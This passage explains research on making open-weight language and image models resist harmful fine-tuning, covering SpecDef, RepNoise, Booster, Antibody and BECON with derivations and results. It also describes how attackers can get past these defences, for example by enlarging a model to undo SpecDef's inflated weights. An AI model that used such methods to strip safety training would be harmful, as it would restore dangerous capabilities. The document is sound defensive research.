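The second derivative is b² along a and a² along b, and the mixed derivative is 2ab − 2. At a = b = 1, the output is 1, the curvature is 1 in both directions, and the largest stable learning rate is about 2. Multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 leaves the output at 1 and the loss at ½, but raises the curvature along b to 1,000,000. The largest stable learning rate falls to about 0.000002.

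This alone doesn't slow the attacker. The gradient along b is a(ab − 2), which is now −1,000. One step at a learning rate of 0.000001 moves b from 0.001 to 0.002 and barely changes a, so ab is almost exactly 2 and training is finished. The steep direction requires a low learning rate, but its gradient is so large that a low rate is enough.

The change delays the attacker only if the task also depends on directions that the defender has not inflated. Suppose there is a third weight c, which starts at 1 and should also be 2, with its own loss ½(c − 2)². Its curvature is still 1. At a learning rate of 0.000001, cutting the error in c a hundredfold takes about 4.6 million steps. With the original a and b, the attacker could use a rate of 0.4 and need only about ten steps. The delay from SpecDef therefore depends on how much of the harmful task the attacker can learn through the inflated directions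 alone.

Training can also fail if very low learning rates don't work in practice. Rosati and colleagues rely on this lower limit, reporting that many language models learn nothing at rates below 10⁻⁶ because the updates become numerically ineffective. They suggest a multiplier of about a million as a starting point. If the lowest usable rate in the example were 0.00001, each step would multiply the error in ab by about −9, and training would diverge.

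All the extra curvature in this example comes from the Gauss–Newton term, which the proof neglects. Inflating weights can therefore raise curvature even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Tests on language models

Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B. One main test was a relearning attack, which tries to restore knowledge that a model has been trained to lose. In this case, an unlearning method called ELM had trained the model to lose knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of such knowledge, and measured its accuracy on 255 others. In the other main test, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 6,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. They then measured its harmful score, the percentage of its answers that a moderation model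 flags as harmful.

Each run ended when the accuracy or harmful score passed 60%, the model diverged, or the training data ran out. A model counted as diverged once its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model. This is reasonable for a model that has collapsed completely, but they stopped each run once perplexity had doubled, so the results don't show whether further training would have repaired the model.

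They repeated every test with three random seeds and several learning rates. They also attacked GPT-OSS-20B on BeaverTails with LoRA. In the table, "some" means that one or two of the three runs diverged.

| Attack | No protection | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio relearning, Llama, 5 learning rates | Succeeds in 26 to 120 steps | Some diverge at the lowest rate, all at the other four | All diverge | All diverge |
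| BeaverTails, Llama, 5 learning rates | Succeeds in 40 to 293 steps | Some diverge at every rate | Some diverge at four rates, all at the highest | All diverge |
| BeaverTails, GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, 3 learning rates | Succeeds in 193 to 580 steps | Some diverge at two rates, all at the highest | All diverge | Not reported |

SpecDef blocked relearning at fairly low multipliers. At α = 2,500 and above, every run diverged and average accuracy stayed at or below 31%, compared with about 25% for guessing. None of the earlier defences in the same comparison withstood the full range of learning rates.

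The BeaverTails results were weaker. At four of the five learning rates, some runs did not diverge even at α = 10,000. These runs stopped long before the data ran out, so they must have passed the 60% harmful score. Too small a multiplier can also make an attack faster. At the lowest learning rate, runs at α = 10,000 ended after an average of 13 steps, compared with 293 on the unprotected model. On GPT-OSS-20B, runs at α = 1,000 and the lowest rate ended after about 16 steps, compared with 580 without protection.

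The worked example shows why. The experiments used a version of Adam, whose first step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. With a = b = 1, that step changes ab by about 2η, but after the rescaling it changes ab by about 1,000η, which speeds up learning unless it overshoots. Rosati and colleagues expected this effect and designed SpecDef for multipliers high enough to cause divergence. A defender who sets α too low, or protects too few layers, may leave the model less resistant to harmful fine-tuning than before.

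The tests on Llama also leave out low learning rates. Rosati and colleagues went no lower than 10⁻⁶ because the unprotected model never reached the target within 510 steps at lower rates. But a rate that is far too low for the original weights can be high enough for the inflated ones, as in the example, so this floor may not hold for the protected model. The results show that SpecDef makes ordinary learning rates unusable, but they don't show that every learning rate fails.

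### Tests on image models

Rosati and colleagues also tested SpecDef on a version of Stable Diffusion from which another method had erased the concept of nudity. Over 205 images, a detector found 346 instances of nudity for the original model and 59 for the erased one. LoRA fine-tuning raised the erased model's count to 311. After fine-tuning, the count averaged 128 with IMMA, the earlier immunisation method for image generators, and was zero with SpecDef at α = 10,000.

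That result required inflating many matrices. Inflating either 25 randomly chosen matrices or all 48 in the cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the image, gave a count of zero. Inflating only one gave 313, no better than no protection. With one inflated matrix and α = 1,000, the count rose to 408, so weak settings may again have helped the attacker, though the results varied widely between runs.

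In a similar test, the attack was meant to restore Van Gogh's painting style. IMMA delayed this only briefly at the standard learning rate, while SpecDef prevented it for all 50 passes through the data. In the strongest settings, however, the fine-tuned model could produce only black images, which counts as a success for the same reason that divergence does in a language model. At α = 10,000, SpecDef gave no measurable protection at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. Multipliers of a million or more gave some protection at every rate.

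### Optimisers that correct for curvature

An optimiser that measures curvature and adjusts its steps accordingly might cancel the effect of SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimisers on the relearning task. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives the curvature along each weight separately. Muon replaces each matrix update with one that has equal singular values. Every Sophia run diverged at α = 1,000, and every AdaHessian run at α = 10,000. The Muon runs did not all diverge until α = 100,000. At α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, Muon reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the unprotected model.

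To explain this, Rosati and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interlocking spirals and computed its full Hessian. SpecDef had increased curvature most in the off-diagonal entries, which describe how two weights interact. An optimiser that estimates only the diagonal misses these entries. They also tuned each optimiser before and after SpecDef, which makes this the fairest test of whether a lower learning rate solves the problem. Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy from 81% to 65%. The accuracy of KFAC, which approximates the Hessian in blocks, fell from 84% to 62%.

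The results for Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, are less informative. It reached only about 62% both with and without SpecDef, so SpecDef had little performance to remove. The theory is also weaker for this method. Near a solution, its speed depends on how quickly the Hessian changes. Rosati and colleagues show that inflating weights can make the Hessian change faster, but they acknowledge that this is guaranteed only under additional conditions.

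### What ordinary users lose

The protected model performs almost exactly like the original until someone trains it. Even at α = 1 billion, scores on four standard benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point. The two models are algebraically equivalent, so they differ only by rounding errors.

SpecDef causes more problems for users who modify the model. Rosati and colleagues tried to get around it with quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, and found that this immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. They counted this as a failed attack, but many people quantise open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, and SpecDef would prevent that too. Protecting every layer also adds so many compensating matrices that the model can double in size, although protecting five layers adds far less.

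SpecDef's biggest drawback is that it interferes with harmless fine-tuning as much as with harmful fine-tuning, because it raises curvature without reference to any data. Rosati and colleagues name this as a limitation. An earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presented it as the method's purpose, describing a global lock that should prevent training on any downstream task. Some developers may want such a lock. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, argues that the risk of unauthorised modification can sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users adapt a model. But a locked model does not count as immunised under definitions that require it to remain trainable.

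Rosati and colleagues suggest making the method selective by linking particular kinds of data to particular singular values, as the condition-number regulariser tries to do. Another possibility is a secret key that restores normal training for authorised users. In the MIT project report *Secret Coordinates*, Choi studies such transformations, which leave a model's function unchanged but make editing harder for anyone without the key. Choi proves a difference in difficulty for one simple type of edit in a two-layer linear model, a much simpler setting than fine-tuning a language model.

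### The limit theorems

SpecDef is easy to undo for someone who recognises it. Rosati and colleagues concede that it isn't secure, because the compensating layers contain what an attacker needs to reverse the change. They decided against trying to disguise the transformation after proving two theorems about the whole class of methods SpecDef belongs to.

One theorem shows that such methods must change the weight matrices to be able to raise the Hessian's largest singular value as far as the defender likes while preserving the model's outputs. The theorem assumes that the inputs have limited size and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives don't magnify their inputs by much, which is roughly true of common architectures. Under these assumptions, the data and the activation functions can each raise the singular value only up to a fixed limit.

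The other theorem shows what it costs to bring the singular values of those matrices down again. Suppose that a network has n weight matrices and that their largest singular value is M. Then for any whole number k, there is a network with the same outputs and at most (k − 1)n additional linear layers in which no weight matrix has a singular value above

M^(1/k)

The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, while the defender's inflation shrinks to its k-th root. For example, a singular value of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 in a network with twice as many layers, to 100 with three times as many, and to 10 with six times as many. The defender can't prevent this by choosing a larger multiplier. If training works once every singular value is below some fixed level, the model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier, so squaring the multiplier just doubles k.

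### What it costs to undo the protection

Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a language model with 360 million parameters. Without protection, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards and raised its harmful score above 70%. They then applied SpecDef to every layer, which increased the model to 876 million parameters. Finally, they measured how much larger an attacker had to make the protected model before fine-tuning worked again.

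| Multiplier α | Approximate increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 times |
| 1 million | 6 times |
| 10 million | 10 times |

The required increase in size grew faster than the logarithm of the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 100,000 to 10 million increases its logarithm by 40%, but the required increase in size went from four times to ten. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together, so those in each layer have to be reduced further than if that layer were the only one.

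The enlargement still needed little memory and time in practice. At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so 100 steps take about 12 minutes. The paper gives 4.99 billion parameters for the enlarged model, which is 5.7 times the size of the protected one. This does not match the tenfold figure, perhaps because the count leaves out some layers. On Llama-3.1-8B with a single protected layer, a very small enlargement was enough even at a multiplier of a billion, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio again passed 60% within 30 to 130 steps.

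A tenfold increase would matter more for a large model. If the same factor applied to GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker would have to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Many individuals couldn't do this, but a government or a well-funded company could. The theorem shows only that an increase of this size is enough for the attack to work, so an easier attack may exist. Rosati and colleagues think this unlikely in general and argue that scaling weights down or lowering their precision would fail, but they don't prove that no easier attack works. For SpecDef in its published form, direct reversal is easier.

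### How far the limit reaches

In the abstract, Rosati and colleagues say the limit covers "a broad class" of methods that control the speed of convergence. In the body, they extend it to any open-weight defence that works by maximising convergence time, a wider claim that the theorems don't support.

The proved limit covers methods that raise the largest curvature by inflating weight matrices. To extend it to all methods that slow training, Rosati and colleagues rely on their earlier argument that bad minima and greater distance from harmful solutions won't work. That argument rests on previous experiments and on theory about typical networks, so it makes such methods look unpromising but doesn't prove them impossible. The theorem about weight matrices also concerns methods that can raise curvature without bound, so a defence that slowed training by a large but fixed factor would not have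 to meet its conditions.

Plateaus are the clearest exception, because a model on a plateau may have no unusually large singular values for an attacker to reduce. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values of models protected by several earlier defences closely matched those of the base model, and that none exceeded about 15. The gradients and loss curves suggested that some of these methods create flat regions specific to the harmful data. They therefore state in an appendix that the framework does not rule out the earlier methods "as a class". The appendix also presents separate experiments against these methods, which are evidence only about the defences tested.

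Nguyen and colleagues' method combines a condition-number term with a plateau term, and they ask whether its protection comes from a larger condition number or from weaker harmful gradients. The limit theorems would be directly relevant to that protection only to the extent that it depends on inflated weight matrices.

Even for the methods they cover, the theorems do not prove that an attack will be fast. They guarantee smaller singular values in each matrix, but the Hessian depends on products of many matrices, and several moderate factors can still produce a large product. Rosati and colleagues saw this when they enlarged the fully protected SmolLM2 model and gradients sometimes exploded. The evidence that fine-tuning becomes practical again is therefore partly experimental, and it comes from one small model and a larger one with a single protected layer.

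Within this scope, the result is still serious for open-weight models, because their developers cannot repair a defence after release. A defence that relies on inflated weight matrices protects only against attackers who lack the knowledge or computing power to get around it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that stronger guarantees will need other tools, such as hardware that checks what software it is running, or encryption that permits only certain computations.

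### The case for using it against accidents

Rosati and colleagues still see a use for slowing training when nobody is trying to get around the slowdown. It could prevent accidental damage to safeguards and help keep a model from learning unsafe behaviour that a flawed reward encourages. It might also deter attackers with little skill or money. The workshop paper compared it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and software. People can break many of these locks, but anti-circumvention laws make doing so illegal, and the law could protect a lock on training in the same way.

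The argument about accidents fits the limit theorems well, since an ordinary user has no reason to enlarge a model tenfold before fine-tuning it. It fits SpecDef less well, because SpecDef prevents accidental damage by making harmless fine-tuning fail too. Lower multipliers would not solve this, because in the BeaverTails tests they let some harmful runs succeed sooner. To prevent accidents while still letting people adapt a model, a method has to hinder training on harmful data much more than training on harmless data.

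## Penalties that weaken the harmful gradient

A regulariser can single out harmful data by penalising the harmful gradient. The condition-number regulariser depends only on harmful inputs, but the harmful gradient also depends on the answers. A penalty on this gradient can therefore treat learning to comply with a request differently from learning to refuse it. The developer applies the penalty during alignment. If it works, when a customer later fine-tunes the model, harmful examples in the dataset contribute little to each update, while harmless ones train the model as usual.

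### RepNoise

An early method for language models tried to deprive harmful training of something to build on, without penalising the gradient directly. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful content intact and merely routes around them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information in those representations. It trains the model on

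L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_harm

The stability term is the usual prediction loss on harmless text. The last term, ℓ_harm, is the loss on harmful text, and training increases it because it has a minus sign. The noise term compares the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) on harmful text with random draws from a bell-curve distribution, and shrinks as the two become harder to tell apart. In a linear layer, the weight gradient is the product of the incoming activation and the error signal passed back from the layers above. If the activations were pure noise, different harmful examples would push the weights in unrelated directions, and their updates would add up to little.

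RepNoise applies the noise and harmful-loss terms at every layer. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during the defence, the model had no protection. Their theory is less helpful for understanding the method. It drops a term that depends on curvature, and it treats large gradients on the way to a harmful solution as obstacles, whereas later methods assume the opposite.

RepNoise was tested on Llama-2-7b-chat with purely harmful training data from BeaverTails, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples and three learning rates. Harmfulness was measured as the average output of a classifier, from 0 to 1, which is different from a harmful score. Fine-tuning raised the unprotected model's harmfulness from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model ended between 0.08 and 0.13. When the noise term was removed from the loss, harmfulness reached up to 0.77. The RepNoise model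 also learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original model did.

In these main tests, the defence and the attack used the same harmful examples. RepNoise also resisted attacks that used categories of harm left out of the defence, with scores of at most 0.14, but those examples still came from BeaverTails. After training on 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions, the protected model scored 0.74. Higher learning rates or a second pass through the data could also defeat the defence, and its resistance varied with the random seed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, suggests that alignment-stage defences may share such limits against attackers who adapt to them.

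### How Booster works

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, target the harmful gradient more directly. They observed that each training step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss, while steps on a harmless sentiment task raise it slightly. They therefore add a penalty that makes the first kind of step less productive. Let w be the model's weights, f the alignment loss (the prediction loss on refusals to harmful requests) and h the harmful loss. Each step of Booster's training works as follows:

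1. Compute the harmful gradient g = ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful examples.
2. Divide g by its length to get ĝ = g/‖g‖, and take a simulated harmful step to w′ = w − αĝ. This step always has length α, however large or small the gradient is.
3. Measure how far the harmful loss has fallen, h(w) − h(w′).
4. Return to w and update the weights to reduce the alignment loss plus λ times that fall.

The full objective is

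minimise f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αĝ)]

The penalty applies to how much the simulated step lowers the harmful loss, not to the loss itself. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximise the harmful loss after this step, but the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

### Why this penalises the gradient's length

A Taylor expansion shows what the penalty measures. Let H be the Hessian of the harmful loss at w. Then

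h(w − αĝ) = h(w) − α g·ĝ + ½α² ĝᵀHĝ + terms of order α³

Because ĝ points the same way as g and has length one, g·ĝ equals ‖g‖. The fall in harmful loss is therefore

h(w) − h(w′) = α‖g‖ − ½α² ĝᵀHĝ + terms of order α³

For a small step, the first term dominates, so Booster's penalty is approximately λα‖g‖. At the default settings of λ = 5 and α = 0.1, this is half the length of the harmful gradient. If that length is 2 and the curvature along the gradient is 4, the first term gives a fall of 0.2 and the second reduces it to 0.18.

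Because of the second term, sharp upward curvature also reduces the measured fall. With a larger simulated step, training can therefore lower the penalty by forming a narrow valley that the step overshoots. A real attack with smaller steps could still descend into that valley. This may help explain why Booster needs a small α. With α at 0.01 and 0.1, the harmful scores after fine-tuning were 4.7% and 8.3%, but larger values produced scores above 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute those failures to unstable training and to a simulated step too large to resemble a real one.

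### The update in practice

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, because the direction ĝ itself changes with w. Booster ignores this dependence and uses the update

w ← w − η{∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]}

This loses little accuracy when α is small, because the update omits only a term of order α². The gradient after the simulated step is approximately g − αHĝ, so the difference in square brackets is approximately αHĝ. The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hĝ, so the update reduces the harmful gradient's length without computing the Hessian.

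Other approximations may matter more. Booster estimates g from ten harmful examples at a time, so it penalises small-batch gradients, whose average length is at least that of the full-dataset gradient. The experiments also used LoRA, which limits the penalty to the gradient with respect to the added weights, so Booster does not directly reduce the gradient followed by someone who trains the original weights.

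Each update needs three forward and backward passes: one on the refusals, one on the harmful batch at w, and one on the same batch at w′. Aligning Llama-2-7B took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment, and used 8.5 gigabytes more memory. A provider needs the extra time and memory only once, because customers' fine-tuning runs stay the same.

### What Booster achieved

Huang and colleagues aligned three models with 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers, then fine-tuned them on data that was 10% harmful. The harmless part came from SST2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AGNEWS (news topics), GSM8K (school mathematics) or AlpacaEval (general instructions). Each run used 1,000 examples, or 700 for AlpacaEval. The table compares Booster with ordinary alignment after fine-tuning.

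| Model and task | Harmful score: ordinary → Booster | Task accuracy: ordinary → Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 33.7% → 8.3% | 93.1% → 93.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 30.7% → 7.1% | 85.9% → 87.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.8% → 6.4% | 15.2% → 17.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 40.7% → 36.7% | 45.7% → 45.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SST2 | 64.3% → 11.2% | 94.5% → 93.7% |
| Qwen-2-7B, SST2 | 25.5% → 1.6% | 94.8% → 95.6% |

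The appendix gives higher harmful scores (23.2% and 9.5%) for what appears to be the same GSM8K test, but the improvement is similar. RepNoise barely helped on SST2 with Llama-2-7B, leaving a harmful score of 32.1%.

Booster's objective has no term that rewards trainability, yet accuracy mostly held up or improved. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary alignment overfits the model to refusals, so it sometimes refuses harmless questions, and that the penalty limits this overfitting.

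Booster's protection weakened as the share of harmful data grew. On SST2, its harmful score rose from 4.8% with 5% harmful data to 25.5% with 20%, while the score for ordinary alignment rose from 21.9% to 61.7%. Booster needed only 50 harmful examples of its own to bring the score down to 5.1%, but with 20 the score was 54.0%. Increasing the penalty's weight λ from 20 to 100 raised the score from 5.2% to 77.2%. The best settings also differed between tasks, which is awkward for a provider that has to choose them before seeing any customer's data.

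Booster's protection is very different from removing harmful knowledge. Ordinary alignment raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, whereas Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore predicts harmful answers almost as well as the unaligned model does, although it refuses to give them. This is possible because the harmful loss is an average over the whole answer, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. A model with a low harmful loss can therefore still refuse, so the amount by which a training step lowers the loss is an imperfect guide to how much safety it removes.

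### Antibody's alignment stage

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, arrive at almost the same penalty by a different route. They want the released weights to lie in a flat region of the harmful loss, and measure flatness by comparing the loss at the current weights θ with the lowest loss nearby:

L_flat(θ) = L_harm(θ) − the minimum of L_harm within distance ρ of θ

Finding that minimum exactly is impractical, so Antibody estimates it with one normalised gradient step of length ρ. This gives the same penalty as Booster's, which approximates ρ times the length of the harmful gradient. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the flatness update reduces to Booster's when the weight on the penalty is constant.

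The difference is in how Antibody sets that weight. Let a be the gradient of the alignment loss and s the gradient of L_flat. At each step, Antibody looks for the direction closest to a that still makes a required amount of progress on flatness. The solution is a + λₜs, with

λₜ = max(0, ξ − a·s/‖s‖²)

where ξ is a constant, set to 5 in the experiments. The weight falls when the alignment gradient already improves flatness, and rises when the two conflict. For example, let s = (1, 0). If a = (2, 1), the two partly agree, λₜ is 3 and the combined direction is (5, 1). If a = (−2, 1), they conflict, λₜ is 7 and the direction is again (5, 1). A constant weight of 5 would give (7, 1) and (3, 1), so the amount of progress on flatness would depend on how far the two gradients happened to agree.

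This ensures that a sufficiently small step along the combined direction reduces L_flat, but the guarantee does not fully carry over to real training. Antibody uses an approximate gradient for s, its optimiser rescales the update, and the full method adds another term to the loss. That term is a refusal objective. Antibody takes the simulated harmful step to θ′ and then trains the model so that it would still refuse from there:

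L_refusal = −Σ log p_θ′(refusal | harmful request)

The sum runs over harmful requests paired with generic refusals. As in Booster, the update ignores how the simulated step depends on the current weights. This objective is mainly meant to support the other half of Antibody, which gives less weight to suspicious examples while the provider fine-tunes on a customer's data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the same three models on the same four tasks. They noticed that the RepNoise and Booster experiments used overlapping data for alignment, attack and evaluation, so they built a separate dataset for each. The next table shows the results of adding Antibody's parts one at a time for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, with 20% harmful data.

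| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Antibody's flatness term alone | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flatness term and reweighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Full Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Booster still worked on the cleaner data, and did slightly better than the flatness term, which accounts for about half of Antibody's reduction in harmful score. In another experiment, the paper reports that adding the adaptive weight λₜ to Booster consistently lowered harmful scores, including from 15.9% to 9.0% on AGNEWS. Booster with this weight should be essentially the same method as the flatness term, so the two results are hard to reconcile and the benefit of λₜ is uncertain.

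The full method did well in most settings. With 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 1.5% on SST2 with 93.6% accuracy, and 1.2% on AGNEWS with 87.3% accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B had harmful scores below 1%, with accuracies of 67.3% and 57.4%, slightly higher than with ordinary alignment. Varying the harmful share from 5% to 25% on GSM8K made almost no difference for Llama-2-7B. AlpacaEval was again the exception, with a harmful score of 24.2% and an accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary alignment. All these figures include the reweighting, so they don't measure the effect of the alignment stage alone.

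### A hybrid with shifted activations

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues combined Booster with Vaccine, an earlier method from Booster's developers, in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026). Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing when something shifts its internal activations. The hybrid, VaccineBooster, first computes Booster's difference between harmful gradients. It then restores the weights, shifts the output of each attention layer in the direction that most increases the alignment loss, and computes the refusal gradient under that shift. The update is the sum of the difference and the refusal gradient, and each step takes about four passes.

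Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails and attacked it with 500 examples, all harmful. After the attack, the hybrid had an average moderation score of 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is safer. But the hybrid refused only 20% of harmful requests, while Booster refused 50%. Akram and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals.

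There is very little evidence for that trade-off. The evaluation used only ten prompts, so the refusal rates being compared represent five answers and two, and the same hybrid refused four in a second run. The moderation tool flagged 40% of the hybrid's answers in both runs, but the paper doesn't report this figure for the other two defences. It also doesn't include an ordinarily aligned model for comparison or measure task accuracy.

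The version of Booster in this comparison may also have been close to ordinary alignment, because Akram and colleagues gave its penalty a weight of 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than the original default. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even a weight of 0.1 left the harmful score at 25.6%.

### Why the starting gradient does not settle a long run

All these penalties act on the harmful loss at the released weights or a short distance away, but fine-tuning can move the weights further. If the harmful loss has smoothness constant L and gradient g at the released weights, the norm of its gradient at distance r from them can be as large as ‖g‖ + Lr. Neither Booster nor Antibody limits L beyond the simulated step.

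Two models with the same harmful gradient at release can take very different numbers of steps to attack, depending on the shape of the harmful loss. If the loss slopes gently and evenly for a distance D before dropping, plain gradient descent with learning rate η and gradient g reaches the drop in D/(η‖g‖) steps, so a gradient ten times smaller means ten times as many steps. If the model instead sits near the top of a ridge, at a distance x = 0.001 from the top with harmful loss h(x) = −½cx², the gradient has size 0.001c and each step multiplies x by 1 + ηc. When ηc is 0.01, the gradient grows a thousandfold in about 694 steps. Placing the model ten times closer to the top makes the starting gradient ten times smaller, but adds only about 231 steps.

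The simulated step is also short compared with a fine-tuning run. A rank-32 LoRA adapter on the query, key and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 25 million weights. If one step of Adam changes each weight by 0.00001, the learning rate in Booster's tests, the weight vector moves a distance of about 0.05. Two such steps in the same direction would cover Booster's simulated distance of 0.1, and its standard fine-tuning run lasts 2,000 steps. Real steps are often smaller and partly cancel, but a long run can still easily move the weights out of the region that the penalty has shaped.

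Adam makes the starting gradient even less informative when all the data is harmful, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Each step on the plateau still lowers the harmful loss by less than it would without the penalty, but the weights can cross the plateau about as quickly. In a mixed dataset, the harmless examples largely determine the divisor, so weak harmful gradients remain a small part of the update. Mixed datasets are also closer to the setting in which Booster and Antibody have been most successful.

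Nguyen and colleagues note that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates. They measured individual gradients and found that after Antibody's alignment, the harmful ones were smaller than both the harmless ones and those of an ordinarily aligned model. But they measured them only before fine-tuning began, so the result doesn't show how long the difference lasts.

Harmful scores better show how the protection fades. Each run in the next table makes 20 passes through the data, so runs with more examples also take more steps. The SST2 results come from Huang and colleagues, and the GSM8K results from Nguyen and colleagues.

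| Harmful score by number of examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, 10% harmful: ordinary alignment | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| SST2, 10% harmful: Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |
| GSM8K, 20% harmful: Booster | 1.6% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| GSM8K, 20% harmful: Booster with refusal objective | 1.7% | 5.3% | 28.9% | 41.8% | 48.5% |

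On SST2, models trained with Booster took 2,000 training examples to reach a harmful score of 34%, twice the 1,000 needed with ordinary alignment. Adding Antibody's refusal objective helped at 1,000 and 1,500 examples but not in the longest runs.

In these tests, the number of harmful examples increases with the number of steps, so they don't isolate the effect of longer training. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of passes over a fixed dataset from 10 to 100. Booster's harmful score rose substantially, while the score for full Antibody, which includes reweighting, stayed below 10%. The weak AlpacaEval results fit the same pattern, since those runs made 100 passes instead of 20, although the task also differed.

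In their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues say the alignment stage aims to produce a model that needs more training steps to become harmful. This is weak resistance, which is more useful for a provider that can limit the length of a fine-tuning run than for an open-weight release. The plateau term in BECON, the method from Nguyen and colleagues' paper on condition numbers, is based on the same idea.

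## Combining curvature and gradient penalties in BECON

BECON adds a curvature penalty and a gradient penalty to the alignment stage. Nguyen and colleagues designed it to raise the condition number of the harmful loss and keep the harmful gradient small at the released weights. These aims are compatible if the model sits on the floor of a steep-sided valley, even though high curvature means that the gradient changes quickly from point to point. The steep walls force the attacker to use a low learning rate, and the floor, along which the attacker has to travel, slopes gently.

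### Why a high condition number is not enough

Consider the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1,000x² + y²)

whose condition number is 1,000, and an attacker who uses a learning rate of 0.001, one over the largest curvature. In gradient descent on a quadratic, as the online article *Why Momentum Really Works* explains, the error in each principal direction shrinks independently of the others. Here each step multiplies x by 0 and y by 0.999.

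The table compares two starting points with the same loss and Hessian. Its last two rows give the limits that Nguyen and colleagues' theorem places on the loss after one step.

| | Displaced in the steep direction: x = 1, y = 0 | Displaced in the shallow direction: x = 0, y = 31.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | 500 | 500 |
| Length of the gradient | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| Loss after one step | 0 | 499.0 |
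| Steps to cut the loss a hundredfold | 1 | about 2,300 |
| Upper bound after one step | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Lower bound after one step | −500.5 | 497.5 |

The condition number is the same in both columns, so it cannot explain why one attack takes a single step and the other takes thousands. The gradient can. If the curvature of a loss lies between σ_min and σ_max everywhere, and L* is its lowest value, then

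‖∇L‖²/(2σ_max) ≤ L − L* ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min)

The steep and shallow starts are exactly at the left-hand and right-hand limits, respectively. For a given harmful loss, a smaller gradient therefore means more of the remaining loss lies in shallow directions, where a high condition number does slow training.

The same inequality shows that a plateau, where the harmful gradient is small, need not mean the model has almost learned the harmful task. That would follow only if σ_min were not too small. With a gradient of length 1 and σ_min at 0.001, the harmful loss can still be 500 above its minimum. BECON is designed to reduce σ_min, and its alignment loss keeps the model refusing harmful requests. Before any attack, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 0.67% with BECON and 0.81% with ordinary alignment.

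### The upper and lower bounds

Let Δₜ be the difference between the harmful loss after t steps and its minimum, and gₜ the harmful gradient at that point. For one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper bound,

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/κ)Δₜ + [(σ_max η − 1)²/(2σ_max)] ‖gₜ‖²

and a lower bound,

Δₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³Δₜ − (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) ‖gₜ‖²

The lower bound holds when κ is above 2 and η is at least 1/(κσ_max), and a similar bound holds for smaller η. Both bounds require η to be below 2/σ_max.

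At η = 1/σ_max, the gradient term disappears from the upper bound, so the table has the same upper bound for both starting points. This leaves the same kind of guarantee that Zheng and colleagues relied on. Only the lower bound can show that an attack must be slow. It rises as κ grows and as the gradient shrinks, which is the argument for combining the curvature and gradient penalties.

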